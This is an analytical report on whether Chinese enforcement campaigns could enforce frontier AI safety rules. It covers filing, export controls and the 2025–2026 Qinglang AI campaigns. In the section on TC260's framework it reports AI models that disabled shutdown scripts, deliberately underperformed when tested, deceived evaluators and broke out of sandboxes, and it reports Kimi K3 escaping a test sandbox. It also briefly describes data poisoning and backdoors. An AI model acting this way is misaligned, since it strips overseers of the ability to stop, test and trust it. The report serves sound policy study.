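# Could China enforce frontier AI safety rules through enforcement campaigns?

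## How an enforcement campaign works and what a frontier safety rule demands

China often enforces its rules in bursts called enforcement campaigns. For a few months, on orders from the central authorities, many agencies pursue the same short list of offences at once and report their results upward. Then attention moves elsewhere. The best-known internet campaigns are the Qinglang ("Clear and Bright") campaigns, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, runs every year. Their targets have included malicious gossip about companies and, in 2025 and 2026, the misuse of AI.

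The AI campaigns have dealt mostly with problems such as deepfakes, missing labels and unregistered services. No publicly known campaign has yet targeted catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harm from, for example, AI-aided biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). But the leadership could use the same method for a new purpose. Suppose Beijing ordered every Chinese developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time) to run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model can give serious help with an attack or act outside human control, and to withhold any model that failed. Could a campaign make developers obey both orders?

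Whether China could enforce frontier AI safety rules through campaigns depends partly on how campaigns work and partly on what an inspector would need to see. Officials used to counting deleted videos may find nothing comparable to count in a developer's laboratory.

### From central notice to closing tally

A campaign starts with a notice. The newsletter Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026) reproduces the opening of a typical one, on gossip about companies. The notice is addressed to the Communist Party's cyberspace offices in every province, autonomous region and centrally run city. It sets a two-month duration, states a goal and lists four categories of problem, with examples specific enough for a local official to search for, such as negative stories timed to a company's stock-market listing.

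The campaign in the CAC's AI notice of 30 April 2026 was larger. It was to last four months, in two stages that each targeted seven problems, according to *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, an English version of the regulator's announcement. The first stage covered the services themselves. Its targets included developers that had skipped filing (the registration and security assessment that public-facing generative AI services must complete with the CAC before launch), weak content filters, unlawful training data, AI-aided network attacks and careless management of open-source models. The second stage covered what people made with the tools, from fake news to "digital garbage" (the notice's term). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the state news agency's English report of the launch, lists the content problems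 first and covers the checks on models in a single sentence.

The centre then hands the work to local offices. The April notice reminded local cyberspace offices of their "territorial management responsibilities", meaning that each office answers for the companies in its area. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) reported that the CAC coordinated the 2026 drive with the Ministry of Public Security and other agencies. Local offices also have some room to choose their methods. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes officials in Beijing directing platforms to upgrade their content-review systems, while those in Shanghai pushed platforms to audit themselves. The work of a frontier campaign would fall mostly on the offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, where the main developers are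 based.

Companies then check their own products for the problems named in the notice and fix what they find, a step the notice calls "self-inspection and self-correction". This lets a regulator with limited staff reach thousands of services. The CAC also relies on companies that other companies depend on. In 2026 the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo rechecked apps they had already listed, and China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, attributes the results of the 2025 campaign to provincial offices and the internal policing of apps such as Douyin and WeChat. For frontier models, this step would mean that each developer ran its own dangerous-capability tests and reported the results to the local office, which so far has no way to tell whether the tests were done well.

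Officials follow up with sweeps. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) describes how the city's cyberspace office targeted six types of violation in 2025, including one-click "undressing" tools and unregistered AI services, and directed Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD to remove content that broke the rules. A company that falls short may get a summons (*yuetan*), a meeting at which officials tell its executives what is wrong and expect them to promise to fix it. The next step is a formal correction order, and fines or suspension of the service can follow. Large companies are not exempt, and Asia Business Daily's *China Expands Crackdown and Sanctions in All-Out War Against Illegal AI Content* reported correction orders for three ByteDance apps.

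Campaigns also rely heavily on publicity. The CAC publishes "typical cases", which briefly describe offenders and their offences. The 2026 cases included social media accounts that used face- and voice-swapping to impersonate public figures, and platforms whose AI agents produced sexually explicit dialogue. Publishing a handful of cases shows other companies what conduct is prohibited and takes the regulator little effort. Officials also name companies outside campaigns. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre listed 35 apps for unlawfully collecting personal data, including the chatbots of two leading AI developers, Zhipu and Moonshot, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

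The last step in a campaign is a tally. On 2 September 2026, four months after the launch, the CAC counted more than 5.61 million pieces of content removed, along with action against accounts, websites and apps. These figures measure effort but not the share of violations caught, because nobody knows how much the sweeps missed. Outsiders can at least search for the deepfakes that remain, but they have nothing to search for when a developer never ran a biological-weapons test.

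Routine enforcement, by contrast, means continuous inspection and punishment by a standing regulator under published procedures. Benjamin van Rooij's chapter *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes how Chinese regulation alternates between long lax periods, when inspections are few, sanctions are weak and regulated firms have strong influence, and short harsh ones, when inspections multiply, sanctions are tougher and the central government watches its local agents. Xueguang Zhou's *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China* explains why the central government keeps returning to campaigns. In so large a bureaucracy, routine administration becomes overburdened and the leaders lose control. A campaign temporarily suspends the routine, cuts across departments and redirects officials towards the leaders' priorities, but it weakens the rules on which the routine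 depends. Campaigns and routine enforcement can also be combined. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2025) studied environmental inspections that return in waves and found that economically influential firms complied better even between the waves. Qinglang is somewhat similar because it returns every year, but its targets keep changing, so companies probably learn less from it than they would from repeated campaigns against the same offence.

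### The agencies and the developers

No single ministry owns frontier AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies on both sides of the US–China AI dialogue, sets out who does what in China, and finds no body that both specialises in evaluating frontier risk and has authority across the field. The ones that matter most here are these:

- The CAC regulates online content, algorithms and data, and runs the filing system.
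- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and shapes innovation policy.
- The Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), manages export controls. In October 2026 it and the science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes export controls on AI technologies and requires registration in the meantime.
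- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, including the cyber police who inspect companies' network security.
- The Ministry of State Security is the intelligence service and deals with threats to the state.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes technical standards. With the national computer emergency team it issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, whose second version (September 2025) covers weapons misuse and loss of control.

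Six developers come up repeatedly below. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Z.ai, also called Zhipu, makes the GLM series. Both companies released new versions in November 2026, according to the state news agency's monthly survey, 新华网's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). ByteDance, which owns Douyin, runs the chatbot Doubao. Moonshot makes Kimi. DeepSeek and MiniMax, also called Xiyu, are younger companies that publish models for anyone to download.

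### Five kinds of frontier safety rule

A frontier safety rule is a requirement meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Most proposals combine some of five requirements: testing before release, limits on publishing weights, protection of weights from theft, incident reporting, and limits on training or internal use. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's involvement. The five requirements differ considerably in what an inspector would have to see and in whether anyone can undo a violation.

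Testing before release means that a developer runs dangerous-capability tests on a finished model and holds the model back if it crosses a set line. An inspector learns very little from the test report alone, because scores depend on how hard the testers tried. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may answer it after some retraining, or with better prompts and tools, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to find out. So the inspector needs the test questions, the method, access to the model and some assurance that it is the version about to be released. Someone must also decide where the line is. Chinese authorities have begun building a safety benchmark, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions concerns about data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements), not weapons. A developer can often make up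 for a skipped test. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, test it late and bring back a safer version, though this doesn't undo what users have already done with it. If the weights are already public, a late test can only show how dangerous the released model is.

Limits on publishing weights are far easier to check. Such a rule might forbid open weights (parameters published for download) above some level of capability, or require permission first. A breach is public, so an inspector needs little more than a web browser to find it. Officials can make a website delete its copy, and the CAC complained in its 2026 notice of open-source communities that were slow to deal with high-risk models, but deletion doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines. The export rules likewise exclude technology that has already entered the public domain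 through open-sourcing, according to the text of Announcement No. 48 from 商务部. Sweeps after release are therefore nearly useless, and a campaign would have to make developers go through an official before uploading. China has the beginnings of such a checkpoint. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account tied to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. But officials mainly collect information about the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and its price, which would not reveal whether a model was dangerous.

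Protecting model weights from theft involves tight control over who can copy the files, encryption, monitored connections and vetted staff. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice, and the absence of a recorded theft is weak evidence of good security. An inspector would have to read access logs, question the people who control access and, ideally, send a team to try to break in. Chinese police have experience with the simpler checks. In 2026 the public security ministry had local cyber police inspect AI models and services that had completed filing. The ministry said companies most often fake compliance by buying security equipment they leave unused and announcing management rules they do not follow, according to *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. It added that failure to prove a rule was carried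 out may count against a company. That is a sensible standard for weight security too, if the inspectors know what proof to ask for. A company can fix poor security if nobody has exploited it yet, but stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recalled, and the public may never learn who has them.

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell the authorities promptly when something goes seriously wrong, such as when a user gets real help with a weapon, an intruder reaches the weights, or a model gets around its controls. If a company reports nothing, only internal logs, staff who are willing to talk or an outside victim can show whether it had no incidents or failed to report them. Pressure from above may not help. Zhou retells a case from 1768, when rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing souls. Local officials risked looking incompetent if they reported a false alarm and being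 accused of hiding a crisis if they kept quiet. The emperor took their silence for a cover-up and launched a campaign, and officials then dropped their own judgment and hunted for plotters. After some months it became clear that there was no conspiracy. A campaign for AI incident reports could likewise push companies from reporting nothing to reporting every trivial problem. Reporting late only partly repairs a lapse, because in a fast-moving cyberattack most of a report's value may lie in the early warning.

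Limits on training or internal use reach furthest into a company's operations. A rule might cap the computing power of a training run, require a pause once a model passes a certain level, or bar a developer from letting an untested model write code across its own systems. These activities take place before there is a product, so officials have no app to inspect or download page to monitor. An inspector would need records of what the chips in a data centre were doing, training logs and a list of what models are permitted to do inside the company. One company's records might not be enough, since developers can rent computing power elsewhere or split a job between sites. Officials can stop a training run and order the weights deleted, but they would have to take the company's word that no copy remained, and the engineers would keep what they had learned. If a model had already escaped its developer's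 control during internal use, an order to the developer would come too late to contain it.

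## What Chinese rules now ask of frontier AI developers

A campaign puts more manpower and pressure behind existing rules, so its reach depends on what those rules require. China's many AI documents vary widely in legal force. Laws and formal ministry rules bind companies, and officials can punish violations. Guidelines and opinions rank lower, and the Administrative Penalty Law bars them from creating penalties. Most technical standards are voluntary, but a small class is mandatory. The fullest official Chinese treatment of catastrophic risk, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is voluntary.

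| Text | Force | Kind of frontier safety rule it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures and filing (2023) | Binding | Testing before release, for content only |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended from January 2026) and incident-reporting measures | Binding | Protection of weights and incident reporting, through general network-security duties |
| Registration under Announcement No. 48 (October 2026) | Binding | Publishing weights, for information only |
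| Export restrictions in Announcement No. 48 | Draft | Publishing or transferring weights |
| Mandatory standard on agent applications | In drafting | Not yet clear |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Guidance | Incident response and control of agents |
| Emergency-response guide (2025) | Voluntary | Incident reporting |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Voluntary | Risks behind most of the five, with no fixed limits |
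| Commitments of 17 companies (December 2024) | Voluntary | Testing and protection of weights |
| Scholars' draft AI laws | None | Permits for high-risk AI |

None of the binding texts requires a dangerous-capability test, and none limits training or internal use.

### Filing and the Cybersecurity Law

Filing is the closest thing China has to a pre-release check. It is required under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. The provider tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial cyberspace office, which checks them and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing. A company whose product calls a model that has already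 completed filing only has to register locally. By the end of 2024, the CAC had listed 302 services that had completed the full process.

The assessment follows a technical standard that names 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs a set of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. None of the five groups covers help with biological weapons or models that evade their operators.

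The filing process already includes much of what a frontier testing rule would need. The company tests before launch, an official sees the results, and the service is not supposed to open until the process is complete. The authorities could probably add questions on pathogens or hacking within months. Learning to judge whether a developer had tried hard enough to draw out dangerous answers would take longer.

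The larger gap is that the measures exclude companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a model, let it write code across its own systems for half a year and publish the weights without filing, provided it ran no public service on the model in the mainland. When officials search for unfiled services during campaigns, they look for apps and websites.

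The measures give inspectors some useful powers over services within their scope. Providers must cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. Officials can warn a provider, order corrections and suspend the service.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure and to strengthening ethics norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no specific duty. Older parts of the law matter more here because they require network operators to guard against intrusion and keep network logs for at least six months. Those requirements would give an inspector some grounds for asking who had access to a developer's weights.

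The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network-security failures to 10 million yuan. That is 0.01% of DeepSeek's latest funding round, which had grown to 100 billion yuan according to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang. A suspension is therefore a far greater threat than a fine.

Since November 2025, binding CAC measures have required operators of critical infrastructure to report sufficiently serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. The measures cover harm to networks, data and the services that run on them, so a developer would probably have to report an intruder stealing a model's weights, but probably not a model giving a user real help with a pathogen or deceiving the people testing it.

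### Guidance on agents and emergencies

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes their contents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside more familiar ones such as data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from).

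The guidelines are not law, though Reuters fairly describes what officials expect when it writes that they "require" all this. The CAC could quote them in a campaign notice or read them out to executives at a summons, and most companies would probably comply. If one refused, officials would need to find that it had broken a binding rule before they could fine it.

A binding rule for agents may be coming. A notice from the national standards committee, 国家标准委's *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划* (2026), orders the drafting of 29 mandatory national standards, including one on basic safety requirements for agent applications. Under China's Standardization Law, companies may not sell products or provide services that fall short of a mandatory standard. If "applications" means only finished products, the standard could require a stop button and permission checks in those products without covering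 the agents that a developer runs in its own laboratory.

In 2025, TC260 published an emergency guide to help providers of generative AI classify an incident, grade its severity and respond. It is a "practice guide", which ranks below even a voluntary national standard, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. Version 1.0 treated loss of control as a distant possibility. As The Straits Times summarises it, nobody could rule out future AI acquiring outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. Version 2.0 added to this scenario a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence that would come first. It also introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control"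 and principles for grading risks.

Version 3.0 describes much of this as present behaviour. Among the risks within models themselves, it now lists taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities and refusing a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples that TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

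TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively and at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement exceed what they can foresee and control. Of the five kinds of frontier safety rule, limits on training and internal use bear most directly on this worry, but they are also the ones that no binding Chinese text covers.

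Version 3.0 grades AI systems by where people use them, how intelligent they are and how widely they have spread. An agent that controls part of a power grid would rank high on the first criterion, and a popular chatbot on the third. These criteria suit products but fit an unreleased frontier model badly, because it has no users or setting yet and can be graded only on intelligence. Leading US developers typically tie safeguards to particular abilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

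The framework adds more on agents than on any other topic. It lists risks in their permissions, planning, tool use and memory, and a new nine-page appendix sets out how to manage these risks. The section on cyberattacks covers agents that form the intention to attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

TC260 acknowledges that others can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of an open-weight model, and that the developer can't update every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them. The opening principles call for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk, which suggests that TC260 does not think such rules exist yet. The same paragraph makes innovation the "first priority".

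This shows developers in detail what their regulator worries about, but the framework sets no score above which they must hold a model back.

### Company promises and draft laws

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them ("red-teaming"), protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and invest in research on frontier safety. The commitments are general and do not require a company to say what test result would make it withhold a model, or to allow outside checks.

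Zhipu had gone further a few months before, when it joined Western developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is close to a real frontier safety rule, but it is still a promise to foreign governments that Chinese inspectors have no power to enforce.

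A general AI law could turn such promises into legal duties. Two groups of scholars have each drafted one, but neither draft is a government bill. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in 2023 and has revised it since. It would have the government draw up a "negative list" of risky AI and require a permit for anything on it. A group from several law schools published its own draft in March 2024, with special duties for "critical" AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it as a separate item in 2025. In August 2026 a senior Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported. Research is an early stage in Chinese lawmaking, so a campaign in the next year or so would probably have to proceed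 without such a law.

The scholarly work that bears most directly on frontier models is a proposal from a May 2026 roundtable of legal experts, summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts suggested three tiers for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would make a simple filing, and more advanced technology would face a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay off the public internet or remain in China. The proposal has no legal force. It drew attention in July because the commerce ministry was discussing something similar with developers, according to the Reuters report *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

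### Announcement No. 48

Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the commerce ministry led about a month of meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which officials from the state planning agency also attended. They discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed, including some not yet released. One of the three said officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Part of the background was fear of Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Two weeks later, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that AI controls could appear in the next revision of China's export catalogue.

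The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it has two parts, a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies whose export is restricted. Exporters need a licence for the restricted ones.

Announcement No. 48, dated 16 October 2026, proposes to add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40, including AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict export of the other 26, including AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

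For large models, 荣 gives the proposed thresholds. The core technology of a model would fall under the restrictions if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

Models that provide services after training on what Chinese law calls "important data" would also be restricted, and those trained on the more sensitive "core data" would fall under the outright ban. Agents have separate thresholds, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once within set limits on speed and consistency. Computing clusters are covered once they have 10,000 accelerator chips.

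The exemptions are wide. In answers to reporters published on the same day, the commerce ministry said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers) receive only the model's outputs, so their use doesn't count as an export of the model. The exemption for technology already in the public domain includes academic papers. Developers who want to open-source new technology on the restricted list would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would be issued almost as soon as they applied.

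The rules described above are still a draft, but the registration duty is already in force. Since 16 October, the commerce ministry, 商务部, has required exporters to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let control of its owner pass to a foreign party. They must also register in any other situation that the ministry specifies by notice. The duty covers exports that were already under way on that date. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the ministry may never notice a developer that wrongly decides it is not.

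The first registrations went smoothly. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television announced the two companies' registrations on 22 October and added that AI companies could carry on with their commercial work "as usual". Catherine Thorbecke's opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is still letting models go abroad while making clear that it can stop them, which seems right. The comment period closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have followed by early December. The registration duty continues until one takes effect.

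### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 under the three tests

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the 2-trillion threshold. Because a model only has to meet one of the tests, the core technology behind K3 would be restricted.

It may well fall short on training compute. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters that a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Large models now tend to use only a small share of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2, the 2025 model, had about a trillion parameters but used 32 billion per token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

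6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

K3 would need more than thirty times as much training compute to reach 10^26. This estimate is rough because later stages of training add to the total, but the gap is wide.

The best guide to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is GLM-5, from early 2026. That model had 744 billion parameters, used 40 billion per token and trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, or about 7 × 10^24 operations. If GLM-5.3 is of similar size, it misses the parameter test by more than half and the compute test by a factor of roughly fifteen. The controls would then apply only if it ranks in the global top ten. 荣 puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro in this position, with 1.6 trillion parameters and a place in the top ten, but does not name the ranking that officials would use. The choice matters because different rankings put the same models in different orders. A model could also drop out of the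 top ten, and so out of the controls, because competitors had released better ones.

荣 expects the open versions of Kimi K3 to escape any real restriction despite being over a threshold, because their weights are already public. The same would apply to GLM-5.3 once Z.ai had published its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also above 2 trillion parameters, but it does not get this exemption because it is closed.

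If Moonshot built a stronger successor to K3 and had not yet published it, it could sell foreigners access through an API without an export licence. It could get an automatic licence to run the model on its own cloud servers abroad, but installing it on a foreign bank's servers would require an ordinary licence, which involves a real review. Posting the weights for anyone to download would again require only an automatic licence. To limit catastrophic risk, the public release should face the stricter review, because the bank is a single identifiable customer and anyone could download the weights.

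### From export control to release gate

The order makes more sense as trade policy, because export controls govern what may leave the country rather than what a developer may build, use or release at all, as a safety rule would. Under the draft, a model that gave excellent instructions for making a pathogen could serve every user in China, and foreigners through an API, without being subject to the controls on large models.

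In its answers, the ministry gives safety reasons, including malicious actors, the uncontrolled spread of technology and the need to keep AI under human control, a phrase Xi Jinping has also used. But the three tests measure a model's size and capability. These are fair but imperfect proxies for danger, since the most capable models are generally the ones that could do the most harm. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, or sealed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Framework 3.0 warns about this behaviour, but under the draft it would not affect K3's status. The tests would also miss a small model trained specifically for virology.

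Officials also have motives for the controls that are unrelated to catastrophe. 荣 traces them largely to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026. Officials wanted to stop companies from taking valuable technology out of China by relocating.

Still, the registration system is already running and reaches developers before they release the weights. To use it to block dangerous releases, the ministry would have to add dangerous-capability results to the form, make the licence for open-sourcing depend on them instead of granting it automatically, and find someone competent to judge the results. The ministry could probably change the form quickly, since the fourth category of registration already lets it add new situations by notice. A conditional licence would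 be a bigger step because the ministry has publicly promised developers an automatic one, and any delay would hurt them in a market where new models appear every few weeks. The ministry could base the conditional licence on the legal experts' three tiers.

The hardest part is finding people competent to judge the models. Commerce officials are used to asking who the buyer is and what the deal is worth, so they would have to borrow testers from elsewhere, perhaps from the bodies that work with the CAC on filing. A developer might also argue that posting weights on a Chinese website is not an export, even though anyone abroad can download them. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered their open releases without pressing this argument.

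With such a gate, Beijing would have a checkpoint before most ways of releasing a frontier model, through filing for public services at home and export registration for weights. Both would come too late to address anything the model did inside the company before the company applied.

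## What the AI campaigns of 2025 and 2026 enforced

The CAC has run two campaigns devoted to AI, one in 2025 and a larger one in 2026. Each began on 30 April and targeted AI services first, then the content people made with them. They are the best evidence of how officials apply China's AI rules when Beijing tells them to hurry.

### The 2025 campaign

The first campaign was to last three months. China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) lists the CAC's targets in English, six for the first phase and seven for the second. The first target in the first phase covered both products that had skipped filing and "one-click undressing" tools. The other five were training data from unlawful sources, weak safety management, missing labels on AI-generated material, people who taught or sold face-swapping and voice-cloning, and products that answered questions in medicine or finance,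 or from minors, without safeguards suited to the field.

Two of these items come closer to frontier safety than the rest. Under the item on weak safety management, the CAC criticised companies that could not recognise what users were trying to do or did not regularly assess their own security. The item on sensitive fields applied to products that had already registered, so officials were willing to ask for more than registration. Their examples were chatbots that wrote prescriptions, pushed people into investments or misled students with invented facts. A future notice could easily add pathogen research to the list, but inspectors would then need some knowledge of virology.

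The second phase turned to rumours, pornography, impersonation, fake accounts run in bulk and harm to minors. China Daily (2025) also mentions content that infringed the rights of dead people and historical figures.

On 20 June 2025 the CAC announced its first results. Officials had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items of content and closed more than 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a correction order to removal. Jiang (2025), in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products*, counts violations rather than products, and one app can break several rules.

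Shanghai's share of the national total looks surprisingly large. TechNode reported that since late April the city's campaign had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, and penalised more than 1,400 accounts. If the local and national counts cover roughly the same weeks, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the posts and three quarters of the AI products removed nationwide. One likely reason is that Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD have their headquarters there, so if Xiaohongshu deleted a post written in Sichuan, the deletion would count towards Shanghai's total. The city may also have kept counting after the national count ended.

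Enforcing the filing rules produced much smaller numbers. Shanghai had registered 82 large models and 87 applications by then, and three services faced penalties for failing to meet the registration requirements. This could mean that nearly every developer in the city had filed, or that officials looked less hard for unregistered models than for posts.

For the second phase, the CAC promised a technical monitoring system and more standardised sanctions. A national tally for that phase is hard to find, and the CAC may never have published one.

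### Missing labels and poisoned answers

Officials continued to police AI content between the two campaigns. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated material took effect in September 2025. In February 2026 the authorities announced that they had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a drive against accounts that ignored the labelling rules, TechNode (2026) reported.

The 2026 campaign added new targets. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) highlights data poisoning and security threats from AI agents and "digital humans", the computer-generated presenters common in Chinese online shopping. Data poisoning seems the most serious, because an attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*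 (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a covert Chinese trade in false data and backdoors.

But the data poisoning that had made the news in China was mostly a form of advertising. 数据猿's *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, an article in a data-industry publication, recounts how a reporter for state television's annual consumer-rights programme went undercover in the trade in March 2026. Merchants were paying specialist firms to spread promotional articles full of chosen keywords across the web, so that chatbots would absorb them and recommend the merchant. The Ministry of State Security later warned that hostile groups abroad were using the same method to spread rumours.

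The CAC listed data poisoning as a target about six weeks after the broadcast. That is fast, but the offence was easy to act on. A journalist had already shown how it worked, and an official could look for it by asking a chatbot to recommend a product. A backdoor would be much harder to find, because the model would behave normally in nearly every test.

### Counting the 2026 campaign

The CAC reported the results of the first phase on 6 July 2026. Officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, removed more than 6 million items of content and acted against more than 26,000 accounts. They had also taken about 1,300 AI goods off sale and removed nine open-source datasets. The CAC didn't break the 14,000 products down by offence, so outsiders can't tell how many had skipped filing and how many were, for example, pornographic chatbots.

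| Results announced | Drive | Products, sites or apps | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First phase, 2025 | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| February 2026 | Missing labels | No figure | 543,000 | 13,421 |
| July 2026 | First phase, 2026 | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| September 2026 | Second phase, 2026 | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

(Most of these are minimums, since the CAC usually reports "more than" a round number.)

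In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, the CAC acted against four times as many products, six times as many items of content and seven times as many accounts as in the first phase of 2025. The 2026 phase had run about two weeks longer when the CAC reported its results, but that explains only a little of the increase. Officials may have worked harder, but they also had a longer list of offences and probably far more AI products to check.

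The July and September tallies may overlap, because the CAC did not say when the September count began. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), from a Guangzhou newspaper group, treats the September count as a total since the start of the campaign. But the September figures for content and products are lower than the July ones, so that can't be right if officials counted the same things both times. Another reason to doubt the article is that it describes as a round of summonses what the CAC called a regular work meeting with platforms in Guangdong.

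The September figures most likely cover only the second phase. If so, the two phases total about 11.6 million items, 75,000 accounts and 16,400 products, sites and apps, with some double counting if the same account offended in both.

Between the phases, the number of products fell by more than four fifths while the number of accounts nearly doubled, because officials had moved on, as planned, from AI services to online content. They had prioritized checks on the services, the part of the campaign most like frontier regulation, for only about two months.

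The offences in the CAC's notice of 2 September 2026 are fairly typical of what replaced them. Some accounts had rewritten the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* to attract clicks. Others had invented footage of disasters and rescues, made cruel cartoons about children or advertised software that runs fake accounts automatically. The only AI services in the notice were platforms with sexually explicit agents.

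### What the CAC credited to named developers

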